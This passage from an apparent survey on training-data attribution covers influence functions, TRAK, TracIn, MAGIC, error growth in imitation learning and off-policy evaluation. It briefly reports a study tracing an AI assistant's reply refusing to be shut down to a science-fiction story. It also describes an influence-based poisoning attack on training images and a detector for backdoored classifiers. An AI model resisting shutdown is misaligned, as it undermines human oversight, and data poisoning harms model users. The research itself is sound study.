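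Grosse and colleagues applied this method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, when the previous record was 300 million. They found that its estimates were about as accurate as LiSSA's and took a small fraction of the computation. They still had to compute a gradient for each candidate training passage, which was a second bottleneck, so they reused each gradient for dozens of targets. For some searches, they also first narrowed the candidates to passages with wording similar to the target's.

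One target was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. In an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages shared phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its subject. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a science-fiction story in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. The calculation covered only part of each network's parameters and a fraction of its pretraining text, so it may have missed stronger influences.

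### Random projections

Another way to shrink the problem is to shorten the gradients themselves. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, do this in five steps:

1. Replace the network's output with a straight-line approximation around the trained parameters. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose input features are gradients.
2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to reduce it from $p$ numbers to a much smaller number $k$. With high probability this roughly preserves the products between gradients.
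3. Apply the leave-one-out formula for logistic regression to the shortened gradients.
4. Repeat with several models, each trained on a random part of the data, and average.
5. Set scores close to zero to exactly zero and pull the others toward zero by the same amount.

If $\phi_i$ is the shortened gradient of example $i$, $\Phi$ the matrix of all of them, and $p_i$ the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for example $i$, the score from one model is

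$$\phi(z)^{\top}\big(\Phi^{\top}\Phi\big)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

The matrix to invert is now only $k$ by $k$. The full formula for logistic regression also divides by one minus the leverage, as in the three-point example, but Park and colleagues dropped that denominator after finding it made little difference. This is unsurprising when $k$ is much smaller than the number of examples, because the average leverage is then tiny.

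Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, worked out how much error each approximation adds. They kept the leverage term in their analysis and found that the leave-one-out formula causes almost no error. The linear approximation causes a much larger error, of the same order as the influence being estimated, but it still keeps large influences well above small ones. They advise trusting TRAK to find the most influential examples, but not to give their exact order.

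Projection can make strong influences hard to distinguish from weak ones. Tong and colleagues compared a training example's influence on an identical test point with its influence on an unrelated one. Cutting $p$ dimensions to $k$ shrinks the strong influence by a factor of about $k/p$ but the weak one only by about $\sqrt{k/p}$. Keeping a quarter of the dimensions therefore divides the strong influence by about four and the weak one by about two. In a simulated classifier with 200 parameters, the ratio of the 5th percentile of the strong influences to the 95th percentile of the weak ones was 1.66 under true retraining and 1.42 with 150 dimensions. With 20 dimensions it fell to 0.42, so the two groups overlapped.

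The main theorems cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes most large networks. They are still a reason to repeat a TRAK analysis with a larger $k$ and check whether the same training examples rank highest.

### Following the path of training

All these methods compute influence at the model's final parameters. An alternative is to track the model during training, which does not require the parameters to reach a minimum of the loss.

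Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, the simplest of these methods. Imagine that training uses one example at a time. Whenever it uses $z$, the loss on a test example $z'$ goes up or down a little, and the ideal TracIn score is the total reduction over all those steps. Summed over every training example, the scores equal the whole fall in the test loss from start to finish. For a small learning rate $\eta_t$, the reduction in one step is close to a product of gradients, which gives

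$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{t:\,z_t=z} \eta_t\,\nabla L(z',\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that nobody trains large models one example at a time with plain gradient descent. The practical version divides the credit among the examples in a batch and evaluates the products only at a few saved checkpoints. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this shortcut can reduce accuracy. The results also depend on which checkpoints are used. When Garima and colleagues looked for mislabelled photographs, an early checkpoint turned up more deer and frogs and a later one more trucks, presumably because the network learned those classes at different times.

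TracIn also does not measure a leave-one-out effect. If a data set holds two copies of an example, deleting one may change nothing, but TracIn assigns influence to both. Garima and colleagues see this as an advantage. However, TracIn also does not account for how later training changes the effect of a step, and the three-point regression shows how much this can matter.

Suppose gradient descent has reached $\theta = 1.643$ and continues with a learning rate of 0.1, using all three points at each step. The third point pulls $\theta$ up by 0.107 and the other two together pull it down by the same amount, so $\theta$ stays the same. With $\theta$ as the target, TracIn still adds 0.107 to the third point's score at each step, so the score grows for as long as training runs.

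*Unrolled differentiation* takes the later steps into account. If training skips the third point in one step, $\theta$ is 0.107 lower at first. Each later step then multiplies the gap by 1 − 0.1 × 14/3, or 0.533, as the data pull the slope back. To estimate the effect of removing the point altogether, the analyst adds up the falls from single skips, one for each step of a long run:

$$0.107 \times (1 + 0.533 + 0.533^2 + \dots) \approx 0.230.$$

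This is the influence function's estimate, and the sum is the same geometric series that LiSSA uses. Actually skipping the point in every step would lower the slope by 0.643, because the later steps would then lack the point's share of the curvature as well as its direct pull on the slope. Unrolling and inverting the Hessian give the same number for a model that converges, but unrolling also works for a model that never converges.

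The general formula for skipping $z$ in step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps is

$$f(\theta'_T) - f(\theta_T) \approx \eta_s\,\nabla f(\theta_T)^{\top}\bigg[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\bigg]\nabla L(z,\theta_s),$$

with the later steps' matrices applied after the earlier ones and any division by the batch size absorbed into the learning rate. $H_t$ is the Hessian for the batch in step $t$. In the terms of Rege's scheme, this estimates the effect of one occurrence under fixed-log replay.

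The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most large models train with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's update separately. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version that also tracks how a perturbation affects those averages, in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* In one set of tests on a small language model, using this version raised the rank correlation between predicted influence and the results of actual retraining from 0.48 to 0.84.

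*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removes the remaining approximations to the derivative. It treats the entire training run as one function from the example weights to the target and differentiates that function exactly. The calculation starts with the derivative of the target with respect to the final training state, including the optimizer's running averages, and works backward one step at a time. At each step, it loads that step's state and batch, records how the weights of the examples in the batch affected the target through that step, and passes the derivative back to the previous step. Adding up each example's records gives the influence of every example in a single backward pass.

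Storing every state of a long run would take too much memory, so the algorithm keeps only about $\log T$ of them and recomputes the rest, which takes roughly $T\log T$ extra training steps. It also fixes the random seed and the order of the data, so the scores apply to one particular model rather than to the average model that the same training procedure would produce.

MAGIC computes an exact derivative, but a derivative only approximates the effect of removing a training point. In the three-point regression, MAGIC would return −0.230, while the actual effect is −0.643. MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, which standard recipes often do not. Ilyas and Engstrom work around this by training for a few hundred steps before starting the attribution, which leaves the earliest data without scores.

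Very long training runs cause numerical problems. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 86 million parameters for 30,518 steps and found that the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step backward through training. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³ over the whole run, which is too large for standard 32-bit arithmetic to represent, and 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Computing the derivative over windows of 100 steps worked well.

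### Cost and memory

In the table, $n$ is the number of training examples, $p$ the number of parameters, $k$ the projected dimension and $T$ the number of training steps.

| Method | Main computation | Main storage |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit inverse Hessian | About $np^2 + p^3$ operations, once | $p^2$ numbers |
| Conjugate gradients | Repeated passes over all the data for each target | A few vectors of length $p$ |
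| LiSSA | Often thousands of Hessian-vector products for each target | A few vectors of length $p$ |
| EK-FAC | One decomposition per layer, then cheap products for each target | Two small matrices and a list of curvatures per layer |
| TRAK | Several trained models, and a gradient from each for every example and target | $k$ numbers per example and model |
| TracIn | A gradient for every example and target at each checkpoint | The checkpoints |
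| MAGIC | 3–5 times the cost of training for each target | About $\log T$ training states |

The first four methods also need a gradient for every training example that the analyst wants to score.

Which method is fastest depends mostly on the number of targets. Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC took 15 minutes on one graphics processor for a single CIFAR-10 test image, and that TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. For thousands of images, MAGIC is slower because it has to go back through training for each one, while TRAK and EK-FAC reuse most of their computation. Questions about policies often have only one target, such as a robot's average success, so MAGIC suits them if the training run is short and smooth enough.

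### What Koh and Liang did with the scores

Koh and Liang's experiments, which made influence functions popular in machine learning, used small data sets and problems that they had mostly created themselves, so that they knew what the scores should show.

The first experiment used influence to explain predictions. Two models trained on 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish correctly recognized the same picture of a fish, but they relied on different evidence. One was a support vector machine that compared pixels, and the other was a large image network, Inception, with all but its top layer frozen. The most influential photographs for the support vector machine were those closest to the test picture in raw pixels. For the network, they included other clownfish with the same distinctive markings, and some of the most helpful photographs showed dogs.

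To test whether influence could find wrong labels, Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or not. They ranked each email by its influence on its own loss. A mislabelled email tends to score high, because without it the model would confidently predict the opposite label. Checking emails in this order repaired the data faster than checking them from highest loss to lowest or in random order. Garima and colleagues later ran a similar test on CIFAR-10, where the first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained over 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions. However, they had enough compute to use the Hessian only for the network's last layer, and they restricted TracIn to that layer as well.

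The third use was diagnosing a mismatch between training and test data. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using the records of about 20,000 people. Only 3 of the 24 children under ten had returned. They deleted 20 of the children who had not, so that 3 of the 4 children left in the training data had returned, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test data. The reason was hard to see from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking a patient as a child. But when they computed influence scores for a child whom the model got wrong, each of the four remaining children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient.

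Koh and Liang also used influence to attack a model. The gradient of influence with respect to a training image shows which tiny changes to that image would do the most harm. They ran a separate attack for each of the 591 test pictures that the dog-and-fish network had classified correctly. Altering one training photograph imperceptibly and retraining the top layer made the network misclassify the test picture in 335 cases. Altering ten photographs worked for all but one.

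The spam and hospital models were logistic regressions, and training only the top layer of a network is effectively logistic regression too. The successes therefore come from models that nearly meet the assumptions of the derivation, and are weaker evidence about networks trained end to end.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers now compute the original formula for large networks. In robotics, *CUPID* states its theory with the exact inverse Hessian but computes the scores with TRAK, partly because the Gauss–Newton approximation works for losses that are neither smooth nor convex. TracIn-style gradient products remain common where speed matters.

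Deng and colleagues describe methods that follow the training path as the research frontier and say they can be used for data cleaning, valuation and selection. For selection, they recommend choosing data during training and looking only a few steps ahead. This often matched or beat scores computed over the whole run, because errors from the linear approximation accumulate at each step. The best look-ahead was longer at lower learning rates.

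The *Bayesian influence function*, another recent approach, replaces the inverse Hessian with sampling. It perturbs the trained parameters at random many times, favouring settings that keep the training loss low, and records the loss on two examples each time. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the examples depend on the same features of the model. To a first approximation, the covariance of the two losses equals the damped inverse-Hessian formula.

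Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use it without any training data. They compare a new input with a small set of trusted examples and flag the model's output as suspicious if none of them accounts for it. On a benchmark of image classifiers with hidden triggers, their detector averaged 0.93 out of 1, against 0.83 for the next best method.

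## How the effect of one training example grows over many steps

The influence formula requires the gradient of the target with respect to the model's parameters. Automatic differentiation can compute this gradient when the target is a single prediction. But if the target is an outcome, such as whether a robot gets a cup onto a shelf, the parameters affect it through every action the robot takes and every state that follows, and the analyst usually has no formula for the physics linking those actions to those states.

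A training example's influence on one prediction can therefore be a poor guide to its influence on the outcome. Suppose removing either of two demonstrations would shift one of the robot's movements by a millimetre. An early shift may make no difference if the robot looks at the cup again before closing its hand, but a shift as the hand closes may tip the cup over.

### A model that predicts from its own predictions

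The growth is easiest to calculate for a *dynamics model*, also called a world model, which predicts the next state from the present state and action. To look 20 steps ahead, a planner feeds the model's first prediction back in as the starting point for the second, and so on. Write the model as $s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t, \theta)$ and keep the actions fixed. Removing a training example changes the parameters by $\Delta\theta$, which changes the predicted state at step $t$ by some amount $\delta_t$. To first order,

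$$\delta_{t+1} = A_t\,\delta_t + e_t, \qquad A_t = \frac{\partial g}{\partial s}, \qquad e_t = \frac{\partial g}{\partial\theta}\,\Delta\theta.$$

$A_t$ is the *state Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the present one. The new error $e_t$ is the change in this step's prediction when the model starts from the original state, so it is the ordinary influence on one prediction. Both rollouts start from the same state, so $\delta_0 = 0$, and repeating the recursion gives

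$$\delta_T = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A_{T-1}\cdots A_{t+1}\,e_t.$$

If the state is a single number, the Jacobian is a multiplier. The table shows how the error accumulates over 20 steps when each step adds a new error of 1.

| Multiplier | Total deviation | Part due to the first step's error | Part due to the last step's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 57.3 | 6.1 | 1 |

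The influence on each prediction is the same in all three rows, but the final effect differs by a factor of more than six. The final effect also depends on which prediction the training example affects. An example that affects only the first prediction has about a seventh of the effect of one that affects only the last when the multiplier is 0.9, and six times the effect when it is 1.1.

Researchers usually state this result as a worst-case bound on the gap between a learned model and the real environment. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an early version. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that if the one-step error never exceeds $\epsilon$ and one step of the environment never increases the distance between two states by more than a factor $K$, then the error after $k$ steps is at most $\epsilon(1 + K + \dots + K^{k-1})$.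 According to *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026), values of $K$ above 1 are normal in chaotic systems and in tasks where a robot handles objects. This is one reason many methods use only short model rollouts, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

These bounds add up the sizes of the errors, but errors of opposite sign can cancel. If the new errors alternate between +1 and −1 and the multiplier is 1, the deviation after 20 steps is zero. An influence calculation should therefore keep the sign of each error.

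### Copying a demonstrator

In behaviour cloning, a wrong action can take the policy to a state that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to go wrong again. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator's action, averaged over the states that the demonstrator visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the chance of a first mistake is at most $T\epsilon$. In the worst case, every step from then on costs 1, which adds at most $T$. The expected cost $C$ of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ therefore satisfies

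$$C(\hat\pi) \le C(\pi_{\text{demo}}) + T^2\epsilon.$$

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the extra cost does grow with the square of $T$ in some problems.

Take an error rate of 0.01 and an episode of 100 steps. If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. The bound allows an extra cost of 100, which is the highest cost possible, so it guarantees nothing. The actual cost depends on what happens after a mistake:

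| After a mistake, the policy… | Expected number of bad steps out of 100 |
|---|---|
| recovers at once | 1 |
| has a 10% chance of recovering at each step | 8 |
| stays off course until another mistake happens to undo the first | 29 |
| never recovers | 37 |

The third row agrees with a formula for sequence prediction that Ross and Bagnell's later paper with Gordon takes from Kääriäinen.

A demonstration can therefore greatly affect the outcome while barely affecting prediction. Suppose only one demonstration in several hundred shows how to get back on course, and the 10% chance of recovery depends on it. Removing it would barely change the average error on demonstrated states, but it would raise the expected number of bad steps from 8 to 37. A score that measures influence on the imitation loss could miss the most valuable demonstration in the data set.

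Ross and colleagues also prove a milder bound that depends on recovery. If $\epsilon$ is measured in the states that the learned policy visits, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator then takes over. Their algorithm, DAgger, runs the policy, has the demonstrator label each state the policy reached with an action, and retrains on all the data collected so far. Removing one demonstration can therefore also change which states the demonstrator labels.

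The 63% figure depends on mistakes being independent, which they often aren't. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents on long tasks, treats independence as a useful starting assumption but not as established. It describes outcomes that tend to be either fine or catastrophic, with no reliable way to predict which.

### Milder growth, and worse

The quadratic bound uses only the average error per step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead bound how far the policy's whole trajectories differ from the demonstrator's. They assume that training minimizes the log loss, which is the negative log-probability of the demonstrated actions. They also assume that the demonstrator is deterministic and that one of the $|\Pi|$ candidate policies matches it. If the total reward lies between 0 and $R$, then $n$ demonstrations are enough to keep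 the expected loss of reward to the order of

$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}.$$

The formula doesn't include the number of steps, $T$. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, the maximum total reward $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows linearly. The loss can still grow quadratically if the policy has separate parameters for each step or the demonstrator acts randomly. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, using experts trained by reinforcement learning. With total reward rescaled to the same range, the imitator did no worse when episodes were longer, and in BeamRider it did slightly better.

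*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) proves that when no candidate policy matches the demonstrator, any next-token method amplifies error by a factor that grows at least linearly with sequence length. A mismatch can arise because the demonstrator knows something that the imitator doesn't. In *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025), an expert that knows the full state of a simulated body trains a policy that sees only recent images. The bound on the resulting loss sums the imitator's uncertainty about the true state over every step.

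Robots are also harder because their actions are usually continuous. The favourable results require the policy to match the demonstrator's action exactly most of the time, but a policy that sets a joint angle may never match exactly, even if it is very close at every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems in which any smooth, deterministic policy learned from demonstrations can have an error in use that grows over $T$ steps like $1.05^T$ times its training error, up to a cap. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps.

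The same demonstrations can be compatible with two different environments, and a policy that stabilizes one can destabilize the other. This can happen even when disturbances die away in both environments, both when nobody acts and under the demonstrator's control. Demonstrations that cover a sufficiently wide spread of states avoid this problem, so an unusual demonstration may matter more than its effect on the training loss suggests.

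The recursion shows how a policy can make a stable system unstable. Once a policy $\pi$ chooses the action from the state, the multiplier becomes

$$A_t = \frac{\partial g}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}.$$

Even if none of the three derivatives exceeds 1, the multiplier can reach 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that a cloned policy's loss can grow like $2^T$ under conditions like these.

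Many robots avoid some of this growth through *action chunking*, in which the policy predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out before taking another. During a chunk of $k$ actions, the policy can't react to the deviation it is causing. A deviation can therefore grow by a factor of at most about $k+1$ over the chunk, compared with $2^k$ for a policy that reacts at every step. For ten actions, these factors are 11 and 1,024.

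Lazzati and colleagues obtain the same bound for a policy that chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an old observation. On a benchmark of 90 simulated tasks, the ordinary policy succeeded 69% of the time, the chunked policy 89% and the delayed policy 94%. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, the ordinary policy succeeded 28% of the time, the chunked policy 75% and the delayed policy 52%. They attribute chunking's advantage on this task to combining predictions made from observations of different ages. The effect of a demonstration on a robot's success can therefore depend on how the robot executes its policy as well as on what it learned.

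### Value estimates that build on each other

An analyst can calculate the ripple effect in value estimates in much the same way. Suppose that removing an example changes every estimated reward by up to $\epsilon$. If the next state's value is already off by $d$, the present one can be off by $\epsilon + \gamma d$, where $\gamma$ is the discount. Repeating this gives

$$\epsilon + \gamma\epsilon + \gamma^2\epsilon + \dots = \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

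This is the same recursion with the discount as the multiplier. Because the discount is below 1, the total error is bounded, but the bound rises from 5 times the error per step at a discount of 0.8 to 100 times at 0.99.

In the blood-pressure example, changing the hourly penalty from −1 to −1.1 lowers the value of low pressure under the always-fluids policy by 0.125, from −1.25 to −1.375. This change is well below the ceiling of 0.5 because three in four episodes end after an hour, which makes the effective multiplier 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2.

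### From influence on actions to influence on returns

A real patient or robot arm has no Jacobian that an analyst can look up. A standard identity in reinforcement learning, the *policy gradient*, gets around this by using probabilities. The expected return of a policy with parameters $\theta$ is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$. The probability of the trajectory is

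$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

For any positive probability, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms in that sum depend on $\theta$. The derivative is therefore

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\bigg[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\bigg].$$

The formula no longer contains the environment's probabilities, so the analyst can estimate the expectation from rollouts, their returns and the derivatives of the policy. This works even if the environment contains collisions or other abrupt changes that have no derivative.

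Putting this gradient into the influence formula gives the estimated effect of removing a training example $z$ on the expected return:

$$J(\hat\theta_{-z}) - J(\hat\theta) \approx \mathbb{E}\bigg[R(\tau)\sum_t \Delta_z(a_t\mid s_t)\bigg],$$

$$\Delta_z(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\log\pi_{\hat\theta}(a\mid s)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

$\Delta_z$ is the example's influence on the log-probability of one action. Under the formula, a demonstration is helpful if removing it would make the actions in successful rollouts less likely and those in failed rollouts more likely. *CUPID* scores robot demonstrations this way.

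The estimate is noisy because it multiplies every action's term by the return of the whole rollout, including the part the action did not affect. For example, suppose a policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of choosing A over B, and currently chooses each half the time. Each choice of A then contributes +1/2 to the sum, and each choice of B contributes −1/2. If every rollout has a return of 1 whatever the agent does, the true gradient is zero, but the estimate from one 100-step rollout has a standard deviation of 5. Averaging 100 rollouts only reduces it to 0.5.

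Subtracting a fixed baseline, such as the usual return, removes the noise in this example. It doesn't bias the estimate, because the sum of the $\nabla\log\pi$ terms has mean zero. The analyst can also leave out rewards that came before an action, since the action can't have affected them. Replacing the return with an estimated advantage often reduces the noise further, but adds any error in the value estimates. None of these changes helps if the rollouts never contain the actions that would have succeeded.

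### Flipped choices and unstable systems

First-order estimates can miss abrupt changes in decisions because they describe the effects of very small changes. Suppose an agent always takes the action with the highest estimated value, and it estimates 0.50 for A and 0.49 for B. Removing a training example raises the estimate for B to 0.51, so the agent switches to B. A first-order estimate predicts no switch, because a very small change in either value would leave A ahead. At an exact tie, the derivative doesn't exist. If B is much worse than the agent estimates, the return could fall sharply even though the estimated influence is zero.

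A softmax policy smooths the jump by choosing actions at random, each with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's estimated value and a larger $\beta$ makes the policy greedier. With $\beta = 100$, the probability of A in this example falls from 73% to 27%. The first-order estimate of the fall is 39 percentage points, reasonably close to the actual 46. With $\beta = 1{,}000$, the estimate is less than a tenth of a percentage point, although the probability of A falls from almost 100% to almost zero.

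Ties also cause problems for statisticians estimating how well the best possible treatment policy would work. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this value isn't differentiable if some share of patients would do equally well on two treatments, for instance because neither works. The paper replaces the maximum with a softmax-weighted average, which gives exactly the right value at a tie. *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (2022) notes that an influence function still exists under a margin condition, which limits how often patients are close to a tie. This problem is milder than the agent's, because the value of the best policy has a kink at a tie, while the agent's actual return can jump.

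Such flips are common in deep reinforcement learning. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studied DQN-type agents, which learn action values, on Atari games. A single gradient update typically changed the greedy action in about 10% of states. In an informal survey of more than 50 practitioners, the median guess was that this much change would take 1,000 updates. An algorithm that widened the gaps between action values reduced the flipping substantially, which suggests that near-ties are part of the cause. Many flips seem to do little harm, though. In Pong, around 5% of greedy actions still changed with each update after the agent's performance had levelled off.

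Unstable dynamics cause a different failure, in which the derivative exists but is useless. A textbook example is the rule $x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1-x_t)$, which keeps $x$ between 0 and 1 but on average doubles small differences at each step. After 50 steps, the derivative with respect to the starting value is typically around $10^{15}$. If the starting value shifts by one millionth, a first-order estimate would then predict that $x$ changes by about a billion, even though $x$ can't exceed 1.

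Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, trace failures of this kind to the eigenvalues of the system's Jacobian and argue that a formally correct gradient may be useless in practice. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that gradients also diverge inside a learned model when a recurrent network's states settle into chaotic motion. The policy gradient avoids the product of Jacobians, so it doesn't explode in this way, but its estimates are noisy.

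### Valuing a world model's data by retraining

An analyst with very little data can do without derivatives altogether. Ghosh and Dutta (2026), in *Action Shapley*, value the training data of a world model by training it on many different subsets. For each subset, they train an agent with the resulting model and record its cumulative reward $U$. The score of data point $k$ is

$$\phi_k = C\sum_{d\subseteq D\setminus\{k\}}\frac{U(d\cup\{k\})-U(d)}{\binom{n-1}{|d|}},$$

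where $D$ is the full set of $n$ points and $C$ is a constant. This is the Shapley value from game theory, an average of what the point adds to every possible subset of the others. It gives two identical recordings equal credit, even if removing either one alone would change nothing.

Ghosh and Dutta tried the method on five problems in running computer systems, such as choosing the size of a virtual machine or setting the cooling in a data center. Each problem had 5 to 15 data points, each a 24-hour recording of the system under one configuration. Even 15 recordings have 32,768 subsets, so the algorithm starts with the largest subsets and stops when an agent fails to reach its goal. By their formula, this reduces computation by 50% to 99.9%, depending on the problem.

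Agents trained on small subsets with the highest average scores did better than agents trained on all the data in four of the five problems. In the cooling problem, the cumulative reward was −119, compared with −205 for the full data. Random subsets of the same size did better than the selected subsets in 9 of 250 trials for cooling and 5 of 100 for balancing a machine's load, but in 31 of 100 for tuning a database.

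The scores were nearly the same for two reinforcement learning algorithms, except for one recording listed at −0.7 for one algorithm and 0.68 for the other, which may be a misprint. This evidence is encouraging but limited. In the virtual-machine problem, there were only two subsets to choose between. Ghosh and Dutta also judged the chosen subsets by the same kind of reward used to compute the scores, so the results don't show whether the selected recordings would still be the best under a different workload. And since the number of subsets doubles with every data point, the method can't score the thousands of individual transitions in an ordinary log.

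## Tracing a policy's estimated value to recorded transitions

Retraining on many subsets of the data is infeasible for a hospital log with thousands of transitions. Gottesman and colleagues could still score every transition in their log because they studied how to estimate a fixed policy's value from it, which is simpler than studying a trained agent. For several common estimation methods, they derived formulas for how removing a transition changes the estimate, so they didn't have to recompute the estimate for each one.

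In their study, removing a record changes only the estimate of how well the policy would work, not the policy itself, because they learned the policy from 346 hospital stays and removed records from a separate 346 used to evaluate it. Rege describes this as a question about an estimator's sensitivity, which is different from asking how a learner would have turned out with a different history.

### Judging a policy by other people's decisions

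The doctors in the log often did something other than what the policy recommends. *Fitted Q-evaluation* gets around this by combining pieces of different patients' records. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced it to check whether policies learned from old data would respect limits, such as a simulated car staying in its lane. Let $\hat q(s,a)$ be the estimated value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. The method has five steps:

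1. Start with any guess for $\hat q$.
2. For every recorded transition, compute a target: the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, $r + \gamma\,\hat q(s',\pi(s'))$.
3. Fit a regression that predicts these targets from the states and actions. Its predictions become the new $\hat q$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Average the estimated values of the starting states.

The target uses the action that the policy would choose in the next state, whatever the doctor did there. If the doctor waited and the policy would give fluids, the estimate relies on other patients in a similar condition who got fluids.

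A learned policy often comes with its own value estimates, but these can be far too optimistic. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies on the records of 44,894 stroke patients and found that the policies' own estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

*Importance sampling* keeps each patient's trajectory whole and changes how much it counts. The weight of a trajectory is the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the doctors' decisions. As in Rege's reweighting of logs, the probabilities of the environment's responses cancel:

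$$w_n = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\,g_n.$$

Here $\pi_b$ gives the probabilities of the doctors' actions, $g_n$ is the return of trajectory $n$, and $N$ is the number of trajectories. The estimate is unbiased if the analyst knows $\pi_b$ and the doctors had some chance of taking any action the policy might take. But it is very noisy. The hospital policy always recommends a single action, so a trajectory gets a weight of zero if the doctors departed from the policy even once. Suppose the doctors agree with it 80% of the time and every stay has 18 steps, the median in the hospital data. Only 1.8% of stays, about 6 of the 346, would then match the policy throughout, and each would have a weight of about 55.

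Fitted Q-evaluation can use the matching parts of the other 340 stays, which makes it much less noisy. But it can be biased if the regression is wrong, for example because it treats two patients as similar when they aren't.

### A chain of two states

Suppose state A gives no reward and always leads to state B, after which the episode ends. The log contains one record of A and two of B. One patient at B received a reward of 1 and the other received 0. With a discount of 0.9, fitted Q-evaluation gives B a value of 0.5 and A a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

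If the analyst removes the rewarded record, B's value falls to zero. So does A's, although nothing in the record of A has changed. With ten records at B and only one of them rewarded, the same deletion does much less:

| Records at B | Record removed | Change in B's value | Change in A's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, one of them rewarded | The rewarded one | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| 2, one of them rewarded | The unrewarded one | +0.5 | +0.45 |
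| 10, one of them rewarded | The rewarded one | −0.1 | −0.09 |
| 10, one of them rewarded | An unrewarded one | +0.011 | +0.010 |

A record therefore matters more when it has few neighbours and an outcome unlike theirs. It also has to lie on a path that the policy would take. Gottesman and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated agent that walked across a plane and earned rewards in certain regions. They thinned out the data in two places and repeated the experiment 200 times. Transitions in one of these places had much more influence than those where data was plentiful, but transitions in the other had almost none because they didn't lead to any reward.

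### Following both routes

For real patients, no two states are identical. The main version of fitted Q-evaluation that Gottesman and colleagues studied therefore takes an average over *neighbours*: records with the same action and a state within a chosen distance. For record $i$, write $\hat q_i$ for the estimated value of its state and action, and $\hat q'_i$ for the value of its next state under the policy's action. If record $i$ has $N_i$ neighbours, counting itself, then

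$$\hat q_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j\text{ near }i} y_j, \qquad y_j = r_j + \gamma\,\hat q'_j.$$

Removing record $j$ takes its target $y_j$ out of every average that included it. If $j$ is a neighbour of $i$, this directly changes $\hat q_i$ by $(\hat q_i - y_j)/(N_i-1)$. In the chain with two records at B, this change is (0.5 − 1)/1 = −0.5.

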